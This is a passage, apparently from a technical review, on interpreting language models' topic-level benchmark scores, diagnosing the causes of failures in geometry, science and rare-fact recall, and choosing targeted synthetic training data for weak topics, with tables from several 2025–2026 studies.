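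The specific abilities also varied with different features of the models. Larger models had more general ability, but size had little effect on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Models with a chat template, which usually means that developers had trained them to follow instructions, were much stronger in that ability and weaker in the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. If topic scores added only noise, they wouldn't move in opposite directions with the type of training. Because these comparisons are between existing models, other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

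Zhu reached a similar result by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks based on paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was reliable with simple linear methods but disappeared with methods based on decision trees. So the second and third factors still seem to carry a little information, although they were too weak to pass the comparison with random data.

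### What a topic score is good for

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes two ways to interpret a test score, either as performance on a representative sample of tasks or as the effect of an underlying ability. Federiakin thinks benchmark developers mostly intend the first, although they seldom say so.

If a topic score describes performance on a sample of questions, it doesn't matter whether geometry is a separate ability. A model that gets 50% on 400 geometry questions will get about half of similar questions right. That is what a publisher needs to know before using the model to check a geometry textbook. The main risk is that the sample leaves something out. As Federiakin points out, no set of questions can cover every situation that calls for mathematical reasoning.

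Someone who uses a geometry score as evidence of a separate geometry ability needs to show that such an ability exists. If one general ability explains the scores on every topic, a low geometry score gives a developer no reason to think that the model has a special problem with geometry. The best estimate of the model's geometry accuracy then comes from its total score and the average difficulty of the geometry questions. That estimate can still be only 50%, which is a real weakness in absolute terms.

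If there are both general and specific abilities, as Hardy and colleagues' results suggest, the weighted average of the topic score and the total is the best estimate of accuracy on a topic. A developer looking for a special weakness would compare the topic score with the score on everything else, but Sinharay and colleagues warn that such differences usually have low reliability. In the invented benchmark, the gap between a model's geometry score and its score on the other 900 questions has a reliability of only 0.41 for both groups of models. With 400 geometry questions instead of 100, it would be 0.68.

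## What lies behind a low score in geometry or specialised science

A topic label says where a model fails, not why. Suppose a question shows the cube of atoms that repeats throughout an iron crystal, marks its edge as 287 picometres, and asks for the density of iron. The model has to know that each cube holds two atoms and that iron's atomic mass is 55.85. The density in grams per cubic centimetre is then the mass of two atoms divided by the volume of the cube:

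$$\frac{2 \times 55.85}{6.022 \times 10^{23} \times (2.87 \times 10^{-8})^3} \approx 7.85$$

A model can lose the point in five ways on a question that asks for the density of iron, given that the edge of its cubic unit cell is 287 picometres. It may never have learned that the cell holds two atoms, or it may have learned this but fail to recall it. It may have all the facts but not cube the edge length. It may misread the edge as 237 picometres. Or it may correctly answer 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre and be marked wrong because the marking program expects 7.85, the same density in grams per cubic centimetre.

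### A test for each cause

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | Put the needed facts in the prompt, and sample many answers without them | Right with the facts, never right without them |
| Fact learned but not recalled | The same | Right with the facts, and sometimes right without them |
| Faulty reasoning | Supply the facts and describe any figure in words | Still wrong |
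| Misread question or figure | Replace the figure with a complete description in words | Right with the description |
| Right answer marked wrong | Have an expert read the worked solution, or change the answer format | The expert accepts the answer, or the new format does |

Each test has a weakness. Giving the model a list of needed facts also reveals which facts matter, and knowing that is part of the skill, so it helps to mix in some irrelevant ones. Sampling is nearly useless on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Ten wrong answers also don't prove that a model never learned a fact, because a model that produces the fact one time in ten will miss it in all ten samples 35% of the time.

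In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 open-ended questions on crystals ten times each, and a question counts as failed unless most of its answers are right. The model fails 50. The developer applies the tests in turn to the questions the model still fails, keeping each change in place for the next test.

| Step | Newly right | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reads the solutions | 9 | 41 |
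| A description replaces the figure | 12 | 29 |
| The prompt supplies the needed facts | 17 | 12 |

The last 12 failures are probably errors of reasoning. To divide the 17 that the model corrected when given the relevant facts, the developer checks the answers it gave without them. For 11 of these questions, at least one of the ten answers was right, so the model probably has the fact but seldom recalls it. For the other six, all ten answers were wrong. The 50 failures therefore consist of 9 marking errors, 12 misread figures, 11 failures of recall, 6 facts that the model probably never learned, and 12 errors of reasoning. Only the six unlearned facts clearly call for more training texts about crystals.

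The order of the checks affects how many failures are counted under each cause. A question with both a misread figure and a missing fact is counted under missing facts, because describing the figure isn't enough to correct the answer. The developer should also rerun some failed questions unchanged, since the model will answer a few correctly by chance.

### Geometry in words and in pictures

Researchers have found weaknesses in particular models on particular tests, but geometry in general is no longer a safe example of a weak topic. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. Claude Fable had reached about 90% on FrontierMath by the summer of 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

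*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) has the best-controlled comparison of words and diagrams. Its benchmark, MathLens, has 926 textbook-style geometry problems, each stored as a list of formal facts such as "AB is perpendicular to BC". A program turns each list into a diagram and a complete description in words, so both versions contain the same information. The table gives the accuracy of two small open models. Vision-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained further on problems with images.

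| Version of the problem | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Vision-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 38.9% | 48.6% |
| Original textbook diagram | 34.7% | 44.5% |
| Diagram redrawn by the program | 33.2% | 36.0% |
| Redrawn diagram with extra lines | 26.1% | 33.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL fails about 61% of the problems even when it doesn't have to read a diagram. Reading the redrawn diagrams perfectly would raise its score by only about six points, so most of its failures have another cause. Vision-R1 loses only four points on the textbook diagrams but almost 13 on the redrawn ones, possibly because its training data included similar textbook diagrams. Testing on only the textbook diagrams would underestimate how often Vision-R1 misreads a figure.

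Chung and colleagues also ask models roughly seven small questions per problem, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. Some models answer these correctly and solve the problem when it is described in words, but fail when it comes with the diagram. Neither poor reading of the diagram nor poor reasoning alone explains these failures. As reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, improved both skills, these failures made up a growing share of the errors.

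Replacing a diagram with text is a valid test of a model's vision only if the text contains everything in the diagram. In *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), which covers problems about curves and coordinates, Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.6% with images and 36.0% with text only, and GPT-5.2 scored 73.1% and 42.0%. The text most likely left out information, in which case the drop is weak evidence of how well the models see. A diagram can also help a model reason. *MIRROR* (2026), a study of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, describes some problems in which the diagram makes the structure obvious and others in which the text saves the model from having to read a difficult diagram. It is therefore better to compare the two versions problem by problem.

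### Rotating and drawing

Some models from 2026 still have large gaps in spatial reasoning. On a benchmark in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 and people scored 87.8. The widest gap between people and the best model, 51 points, was in tasks about how a scene looks from another viewpoint. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy at mentally rotating a scene by 90 degrees ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model.

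Some models fail at rotation even when the task is entirely in words. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports pass rates on a rotation task of 1.9% for GPT-4o, 8.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and zero for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5 Flash. On a related yes-or-no check, GPT-4o scored 76.9%, DeepSeek 50.0%, Gemini 4.2% and Qwen zero. Guessing should get about half of such questions right, so a fixed habit of answering one way, or a marking rule that rejects the form of the answer, would explain a score near zero better than poor spatial ability. The zeros on the rotation task are also suspect until someone reads the models' answers.

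Models that can solve geometry problems can be bad at drawing the diagrams. Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Is Not Drawing*, collected 954 olympiad problems, each with a diagram that a person had coded in Asymptote, a drawing language. They had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 write code for the same diagrams. On average, only 36% of the programs ran. Another model scored the pictures against the originals, and no average score was above 53.2 out of 100.

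Peng and colleagues gave the models the full written solution to test whether they drew badly because they hadn't solved the problem. The picture scores of all five models fell slightly, and the researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in constructing the figure. That is probably part of it, but code that doesn't run is a programming failure, and a model might draw better in a language it has seen more often. The study tested only one drawing language. It also took the models' solving ability from published scores on AIME 2025, a general mathematics competition, and some of those scores were for related models. It therefore can't show whether a model could solve the same problems it drew badly.

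### Results by field of mathematics

The newest comparison across advanced fields, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026), tested nine models on 341 tasks from 24 textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources. Each task was to prove a stated theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a correct answer can't be marked wrong for unusual notation. Three of the models scored as follows on eight of the sources.

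| Source | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| The Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 28 | 27 |
| Arithmetic geometry | 26 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Lie groups and algebras | 28 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Algebraic geometry | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
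| All 24 sources | 341 | 281 | 211 | 179 |

Claude Opus 5 proved one of the eight theorems from a lecture course on algebraic geometry, but 28 of 32 from the Stacks Project, an online reference work on the same field. The label "algebraic geometry" therefore predicts very little. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that any model specialised in a field. Success depended more on how much supporting theory the model had to build because Lean's library of proved mathematics doesn't yet contain it. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the code in GPT-6 Astra's accepted proofs, and fewer models could prove the theorems with longer proofs. The nine models' average success rate fell from 66.4% on tasks with one gap to fill to 32.5% on tasks with several.

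Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash also attempted the same tasks with and without the textbook passage, which includes a proof in ordinary language. Opus 5 proved 204 theorems with the passage and 200 without it, and Gemini proved 136 and 133. These models generally didn't fail for lack of the mathematical argument, though there were exceptions, such as the Nagell–Lutz theorem on elliptic curves, which Opus 5 proved only with the passage.

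Test conditions made a much larger difference. On the 230 tasks with one gap, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 163 theorems when it could run its code through Lean and revise it, but only six when it had to write the proof in a single reply.

### Facts that are rare in training text

Low scores in specialised science are usually blamed on facts that appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them. Earlier studies found that models do worse on rare facts and mostly attributed this to limited capacity. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by separating facts a model hasn't learned from facts it has learned but can't recall.

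The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where Oasis played its first gig. They used two tests to check whether a model had learned a fact. One gave the model the passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue, and the other ended the passage with a direct question. The passage recreates the conditions in which the model probably met the fact. They tested recall with four questions without the passage, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played there). A question counted as right if most of eight answers were right. A fact counted as learned if the model passed either test with the passage, and as known only if it passed all four questions without it.

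GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had learned 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without thinking (writing out intermediate steps first), and 11–12% with thinking. Smaller models had learned fewer of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to learn 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to learn 23%.

The researchers used a Wikipedia page's number of visits as a stand-in for how common its facts are. Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most visited fifths of the pages were:

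| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if learned | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, if learned | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The rarity of a fact made a difference of five points to learning and 21 points to recall. For models like this one, a low score on obscure facts is therefore weak evidence that the facts were missing from training.

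However, the definitions exaggerate the contrast. If results were independent, a model that passes any single test 90% of the time, with or without the passage, would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time and all four questions 66% of the time. That gap would look like a large failure of recall. Real results on one fact aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller. A hundred words of context may also let a model infer an answer it never learned.

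The effect of thinking is better evidence. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had learned but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't learned. If thinking mainly helped models guess, the two rates should be closer. Changing the answer format gives similar evidence. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed (74% against 82.9%), but for most of the 13 models, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

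Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a smaller hint by starting their replies with the first token of the correct answer (a word or fragment of a word) and letting them finish. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token made the models worse. The hint gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact. But the models also solved most of the corrected questions through their own sampled reasoning.

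The hint was also more likely to correct an error when the model had been close to the right token. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when the token ranked below the thousandth.

All these facts come from Wikipedia or general trivia. A reaction yield that appears in one journal article is far rarer than anything in an encyclopedia, and frontier models may well not have learned it. Profiling a frontier model on the Wikipedia facts cost about $500, so a developer with a collection of specialised texts could afford to repeat the test with facts from those texts.

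### Results in biology, chemistry and physics

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, tested 14 models on 13 recent science olympiads, with marks for each step of a solution. The models came close to full marks in biology and did worst in chemistry. Gemini 3 Flash got 94% of the marks in the 2023 international biology olympiad, 93% in the 2026 physics olympiad and 84% in the 2026 chemistry olympiad. But the biology exam has fixed answers that a program can mark, while the other two need written solutions, so the format may explain part of biology's lead. Even in chemistry, Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.7 points out of 60 on the 2025 olympiad, well above the 36.6 needed for a gold medal.

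Chemistry scores varied widely between exams. Gemini 3 Flash got 93.5% on the US national olympiad and 59.6% on the Chinese one. Olympiad medallists who read the models' solutions seldom blamed missing terminology. They more often found misread figures, inexact molecular structures, and long solutions that lost consistency. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models one part of a problem at a time instead of the whole problem at once, scores rose in all 16 comparisons. This change alone raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 2025 chemistry olympiad from 31.2 to 41.7 points, moving it from silver to gold.

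In physics, marking and faulty questions explain most of the apparent weakness. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists read the questions, reference solutions and model answers from their own subfields in six benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 errors to the benchmark, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. In one case a program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the stored answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number. The table gives average accuracy on four of the benchmarks before and after the corrections.

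| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter) | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt (research-level) | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

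The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. On Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in. This may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol over the other models. Gemini had no tools on the last three benchmarks while the others did, which may partly explain its lower scores. A separate review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), found wrong reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari and colleagues removed a larger share, 86 of 202, but they also removed questions with missing assumptions.

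CritPt gives the strongest evidence that marking affects scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on all 70 questions was 32.3%. When physicists marked its answers to 56 of those questions against solutions they had derived themselves, it scored 82.6%, with the questions unchanged.

Some real errors remained, including misreadings and faulty reasoning. On a question about vacuum diagrams in quantum field theory, GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors. On a double-slit problem, it used the wavelength it had been instructed to leave out. In both cases, the model knew the physics but misread the question. On a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to fragments that may land at different times, where the rule doesn't hold. This was a reasoning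 error that putting the rule in the prompt would not have prevented.

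## Choosing training data by weak topic

Targeted data is training data that a developer collects or writes because a model is weak on its topic. It can teach the model facts it never learned, and practice problems can also strengthen recall and reasoning. It does not fix a wrong answer key or a marking program that rejects correct units.

### The procedure

A careful round of targeted training has seven steps:

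1. Test the model on one set of items and list its weak topics, allowing for chance and for hard or faulty questions.
2. Collect examples on those topics, or have another model (the teacher) write them.
3. Check the answers, for instance by having the teacher solve each problem several times and keeping the problems on which its answers agree.
4. Drop problems that are too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.
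5. Train the model on the new examples, usually mixed with old ones.
6. Train a second copy on an equal amount of untargeted data.
7. Test both copies on held-out items, in the targeted topics and in all the others.

Training a second copy of the model on mixed problems shows how much the targeting added. Suppose geometry accuracy rises from 50% to 58% after training on new geometry problems, but to 56% after training on the same number of mixed mathematics problems. Choosing geometry then added two of the eight points. A developer who compared the result only with the score before training would credit all eight points to the choice of topic, including any gain from regression to the mean.

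### Data for the weaknesses EvalTree finds

Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's list of weaknesses is a better guide for writing training data than a general description of the benchmark. They started with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python. With the accuracy threshold at 40%, EvalTree reported nine weaknesses on MATH and five on DS-1000.

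For each new question, the researchers picked one of the weaknesses at random. They gave GPT-4o mini five benchmark questions from that group, and it wrote a new question on the same skill and then answered it. For comparison, the same model wrote questions from a description of general mathematical reasoning or general Python coding. Each strategy produced only 128 examples, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

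The EvalTree data raised accuracy on held-out questions from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, with a standard error of 0.3 points, and from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000. The 3.7-point gain on MATH was 2.5 times the gain of about 1.5 points from the general description. The EvalTree data also did slightly better than real benchmark questions from the set that the researchers had used to find the weaknesses.

This is a fair test of targeting because both strategies used the same writer, amount of data and training recipe. However, the general description left out precalculus, one of MATH's seven subjects. This may have put the comparison data at a small disadvantage, although the five sample questions could still come from any subject.

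A bigger worry is that some of the 128 solutions used for training were probably wrong. GPT-4o mini wrote them, and it gets only about half of MATH's questions on geometry with trigonometry right. Zeng and colleagues describe no check on its answers. The trained model still improved, so it may have learned something more general, such as how to set out a solution. The researchers report only overall accuracy after training, so it is unclear whether the gain came in the nine weak areas.

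The gain also depended on how the tree grouped the items. With a different clustering algorithm, the improvement on DS-1000 fell from 7.7 points to 4.2, while the result on MATH barely changed.

### Practice problems from persistent failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, used targeted problems in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on an initial set of mathematics problems and recorded the model's accuracy $a_{i,t}$ on each problem $i$ in each pass $t$ through the set. A problem is a persistent failure if

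$$\max_t a_{i,t} < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{slope}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,T}) < 0$$

A problem counts if accuracy on it falls from 30% to 20% to 10%, but not if accuracy rises from 10% to 20% to 40%, because then the model is learning it. Read literally, the rule also excludes a problem that the model never solves, since a flat line at zero has no downward slope. The researchers' description in words includes such problems, so the software may treat them separately.

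Llama 3.3 70B then listed the concepts behind the persistent failures and combined concepts from the same subject into new problems. The budget of $N$ new problems was divided between subjects in proportion to the failure rate $F_t$, the share of a subject's initial problems that were persistent failures:

$$n_t = N\,\frac{F_t}{\sum_u F_u}$$

If the failure rates in three subjects were 20%, 15% and 5%, a budget of 40,000 problems would give them 20,000, 15,000 and 5,000.

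Every problem had to pass three checks. Two large models rated it for accuracy and solvability. A reasoning model answered it several times, and the researchers kept it only if at least half of the answers agreed. Finally, the model in training attempted the problem, and the researchers kept it only if the model was right in roughly 25% to 75% of attempts.

The last filter follows from how the training method, GRPO, works. It has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training signal for answer $i$ is

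$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

When three of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a signal of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The filter also catches broken problems. In one synthetic problem, D was the midpoint of side BC of a triangle, but BD was three units longer than DC, which is impossible. The model never matched the stored answer, so the filter would have removed the problem.

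### How large the gains from SwS were

The comparison models trained for the same number of extra steps on the original problems alone. The targeted problems raised average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks from 46.7% to 56.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Those averages give equal weight to every benchmark, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, which have only 30 questions each. On AIME 2025, the larger comparison model got 2 questions right in the single run used in the average, and the SwS model got 12. Over 32 runs, they averaged 24.6% and 31.8%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 7. With the 32-run scores for both AIME tests, the average gains fall to 8.3 and 4.3 points. On the five benchmarks that are not small competition tests, the gains are 5.6 and 4.0 points, still a solid improvement.

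The 3-billion-parameter version improved by 2.5 points, while a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote, checked and answered its own practice problems improved by 1.2 points.

Liang and colleagues also counted how many of the earlier persistent failures the 7-billion-parameter model could now solve. Training on the targeted set had its largest advantage over further training on the original problems in the model's weakest subjects, at 20% in intermediate algebra and 5% each in geometry and precalculus. These problems came from the training set, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do on unseen questions in the same subjects.

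Continued training on old problems is a weak baseline, since 40,000 new problems on any subject might have helped. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with existing problems from the large Big-Math collection. One model trained on 40,000 problems similar to its failures, and another trained on 40,000 chosen at random. The targeted problems produced higher accuracy. The model given random problems quickly mastered them, and they then provided no further training signal.

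That result may owe more to difficulty than to topic, because problems that resemble a model's failures are harder for it than random ones. In a separate comparison of easy, medium and hard synthetic problems, the easy ones gave the fastest early gains but then stopped helping, while the gains from the hardest lasted longest. The weak-topic experiment had no control with random topics and the same difficulty, which would show whether topic also matters.

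### Random questions that did nearly as well

An Alibaba team ran a stricter test of targeted training data for *IndustryLLM* (2026), a model for industrial purchasing. The released model has 35 billion parameters, but the team tested its choice of data on a 2-billion-parameter model. A teacher model wrote about 113,000 questions from documents in the training data. The small model answered each question at least eight times, and the team counted a question as a weakness if the answers scored low mainly because of factual errors. About 34,000 questions (30.1%) counted as weaknesses.

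Three copies of the model then went through the same final stage of training with equal numbers of tokens. One was trained only on ordinary documents, one was also trained on 25,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's weak topics, and one was trained on 25,000 pairs sampled uniformly from the whole pool. A judge model scored their answers to 5,000 held-out questions from 0 to 5.

| Final training data | Average score |
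|---|---|
| Documents only | 2.159 |
| Documents and uniformly sampled questions | 2.206 |
| Documents and questions on weaknesses | 2.217 |

The targeted model beat the one with uniformly sampled questions in 51.6% of head-to-head comparisons. Uniform sampling produced about four-fifths of the gain over documents alone, so most of the benefit came from the question-and-answer format.

If there were no ties, 5,000 comparisons give a standard error of 0.7 points, so 51.6% is slightly more than two standard errors above 50%. This standard error accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test. The team trained each copy once, and another random seed could plausibly shift the result by more than 1.6 points.

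About 7,500 of the 25,000 questions in the uniform sample would also have been on weak topics. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of such questions, a control with none of them would have widened the gap in scores from 0.011 to only about 0.016. So this overlap doesn't explain why the advantage of targeting was small.

### When the teacher can't solve the problems

*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve a company's 7-billion-parameter model at competitive programming. The model was already in use, and its training mixture had a fixed size. New examples could replace at most 2% of the roughly 650,000 coding examples.

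The researchers first checked that the model failed consistently. They ran it three times on 65 problems from the programming site Codeforces, with three attempts per problem in each run, and kept only the 43 that it failed on all nine attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem would fail nine times in a row only 4% of the time, so this rule excludes most problems the model failed by bad luck.

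A language model then named the concepts behind the failures, such as dynamic programming, and another wrote 41,280 new problems on them. Removing near-duplicates left 20,292, of which a judge model approved 4,064. The teacher had up to four attempts at each, and the researchers kept any solution that was valid Python.

This produced only 3,412 solutions, which covered 1,044 of the 4,064 problems. The problems a teacher can solve tend to be easier, so a set built this way can leave out the harder problems it was meant to add.

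The researchers regenerated the sample test cases, because some contradicted the problem statement, and put a list of the problem's constraints at the start of the teacher's reasoning. With the same limit of four attempts, these changes raised the number of solutions to 9,697 and the number of problems with at least one solution to 2,699. The average attempt also used 28% fewer tokens.

To compare the two pipelines fairly, the researchers took 3,412 solutions from each, covering all 2,699 problems in the improved version. Each set replaced duplicates and alternative answers in the training mixture. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The researchers did not use LiveCodeBench, which has 175 problems, to find the failures.

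| Training mixture | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples only | 12.6% | 42.6% |
| With improved solutions | 15.2% | 48.8% |

The first pipeline's 3,412 solutions also helped, raising the LiveCodeBench score to 47.2%, but the score was only 43.8% when the researchers added the same solutions without removing anything. The two mixtures differed by little more than 1% of their examples, so a 3.4-point gap would be surprising. The researchers trained one model per mixture, so some of this gap, and some of the headline gains, may be variation between training runs. Their confidence intervals don't include that variation because they cover only the choice of test problems.

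The experiment is good evidence that solvable, varied problems make better training data. It doesn't compare targeted coding problems with random ones, because both pipelines started from the model's failures.

### Why the results differ

The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the researchers compared the targeted data with.

| Experiment | Comparison | Does it isolate the choice of topic? |
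|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Same number of examples from a general description | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, main test | More training on the original problems | No, the other model got no new problems |
| Liang and colleagues, Big-Math | Same number of random problems | Partly, since difficulty also differed |
| *IndustryLLM* | Same number of uniformly sampled questions | Yes |
| Rajbahadur and colleagues | No new data, or targeted data from a weaker pipeline | No |

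In the two cleanest experiments, targeting weak topics gave a large relative benefit in EvalTree and almost none in *IndustryLLM*. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the untargeted data. A model that writes 128 questions from the words "general mathematical reasoning" will probably produce fairly ordinary ones. Alibaba's uniform sample came from a varied pool that already matched the test, so targeting had less room to help.

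The amount of data may matter too. If the same 30% of random examples concerned a model's weaknesses, a set of 128 would include only about 40 such examples, which may be too few. A set of 25,000 would include 7,500, which may be enough for most of the improvement.

The held-out test in the Alibaba experiment also covered the whole range of questions, so its average score would not show whether targeting helped a lot on weak questions and slightly hurt the rest. The team could check this by calculating separate scores for weak and other questions from the answers it already has.

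### A teacher who is weak in the same topic

When the model being trained is among the best available, no stronger teacher exists. Liang and colleagues tested this case with reference answers from a teacher weaker overall than the student, and their results by subject show what the teacher contributed.

| Subject | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus | 63.2% | 71.2% | 74.6% | +11.4 |
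| Counting and probability | 71.2% | 81.4% | 80.4% | +9.2 |
| Number theory | 86.4% | 93.0% | 95.1% | +8.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 58.7% | 64.3% | 64.4% | +5.7 |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 95.5% | 97.7% | +3.9 |
| Prealgebra | 87.7% | 88.2% | 90.5% | +2.8 |
| Geometry | 66.8% | 63.0% | 67.5% | +0.7 |

Geometry was the only subject in which the teacher scored below the student, and the student improved least there. Across the seven subjects, the student's gain had a correlation of 0.93 with the teacher's lead. Chance accounts for part of this, because if the student's starting score is low by luck, both its gain and the teacher's lead are larger. The correlation is still strong enough to suggest that developers should test the teacher on a weak topic before using it to write training data for that topic.

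The student improved even in subjects where it nearly matched the teacher, and the difficulty filter is probably part of the reason. If the teacher's answer to a problem is wrong, the student rarely gives the same wrong answer, so its measured accuracy is close to zero and the filter drops the problem. But the filter also drops problems that the teacher answered correctly and the student can't yet solve. In a subject where the teacher makes many mistakes, the remaining problems will mostly be ones that both models can already solve.

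Without such a filter, a poor teacher can do harm. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), pretraining a language model on low-quality synthetic text made it perform worse even after further training on real text, while medium-quality text helped a little. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), training on Game of 24 number puzzles that the teacher had made up gave slightly lower scores than training on its answers to existing puzzles, which suggests that some of the invented puzzles were poor.

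### Whether the weakest topic deserves the most data

Allocating the budget according to failure rate, as SwS does, assumes that the weakest topic will gain the most from more data. Suppose 1,000 examples would raise accuracy from 50% to 52% in geometry and from 70% to 78% in chemistry. If both topics matter equally, the examples are four times as useful in chemistry, although geometry is 20 points weaker. Geometry should come first only if it matters more than four times as much as chemistry.

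More generally, the next batch of data should go to the topic with the largest value of

$$\frac{w_t \,\Delta_t}{c_t}$$

where $w_t$ is the importance of topic $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the expected gain in accuracy from the batch, and $c_t$ is its cost. The current score matters only because it limits how large $\Delta_t$ can be.

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) gives unusually clear evidence that gains differ between weak topics. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on BLiMP, which covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. In each pair of sentences, the model should assign a higher probability to the correct one. They then picked the nine contrasts with the lowest scores, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

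For each of the nine, they trained a new model with 1% of the text replaced by synthetic documents containing about 3,000 sentences of the right kind. They also trained a control model with 1% replaced by random synthetic text. The results for five of the nine follow.

| Kind of contrast | Original | Random text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "ever" in the scope of "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
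| Quantifiers after "there is" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "Wh-" words and "that" across long gaps | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| Reflexive pronouns moved to the front | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Reflexive pronouns with a distracting noun nearby | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

The first three topics started within three points of one another, yet the same amount of targeted text raised them by 48.5, 28.4 and 17.4 points. It did not improve the last topic. Dividing the budget by failure rate would have given the first three nearly equal shares. Random text did little for most of the topics, so the gains here came from the targeting. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the approach works on larger ones.

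Some topics also need very little training data. For reflexive pronouns at the front of a sentence, about 30 example sentences raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%, and a hundred times as many raised it to 78.9%. Giving that topic a large share of the training examples would have wasted most of that share.

### Dividing a budget by expected gain

A developer can estimate gains before spending the whole budget by training on small samples of different sizes. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, do this for each subset of the data and fit a learning curve of the form

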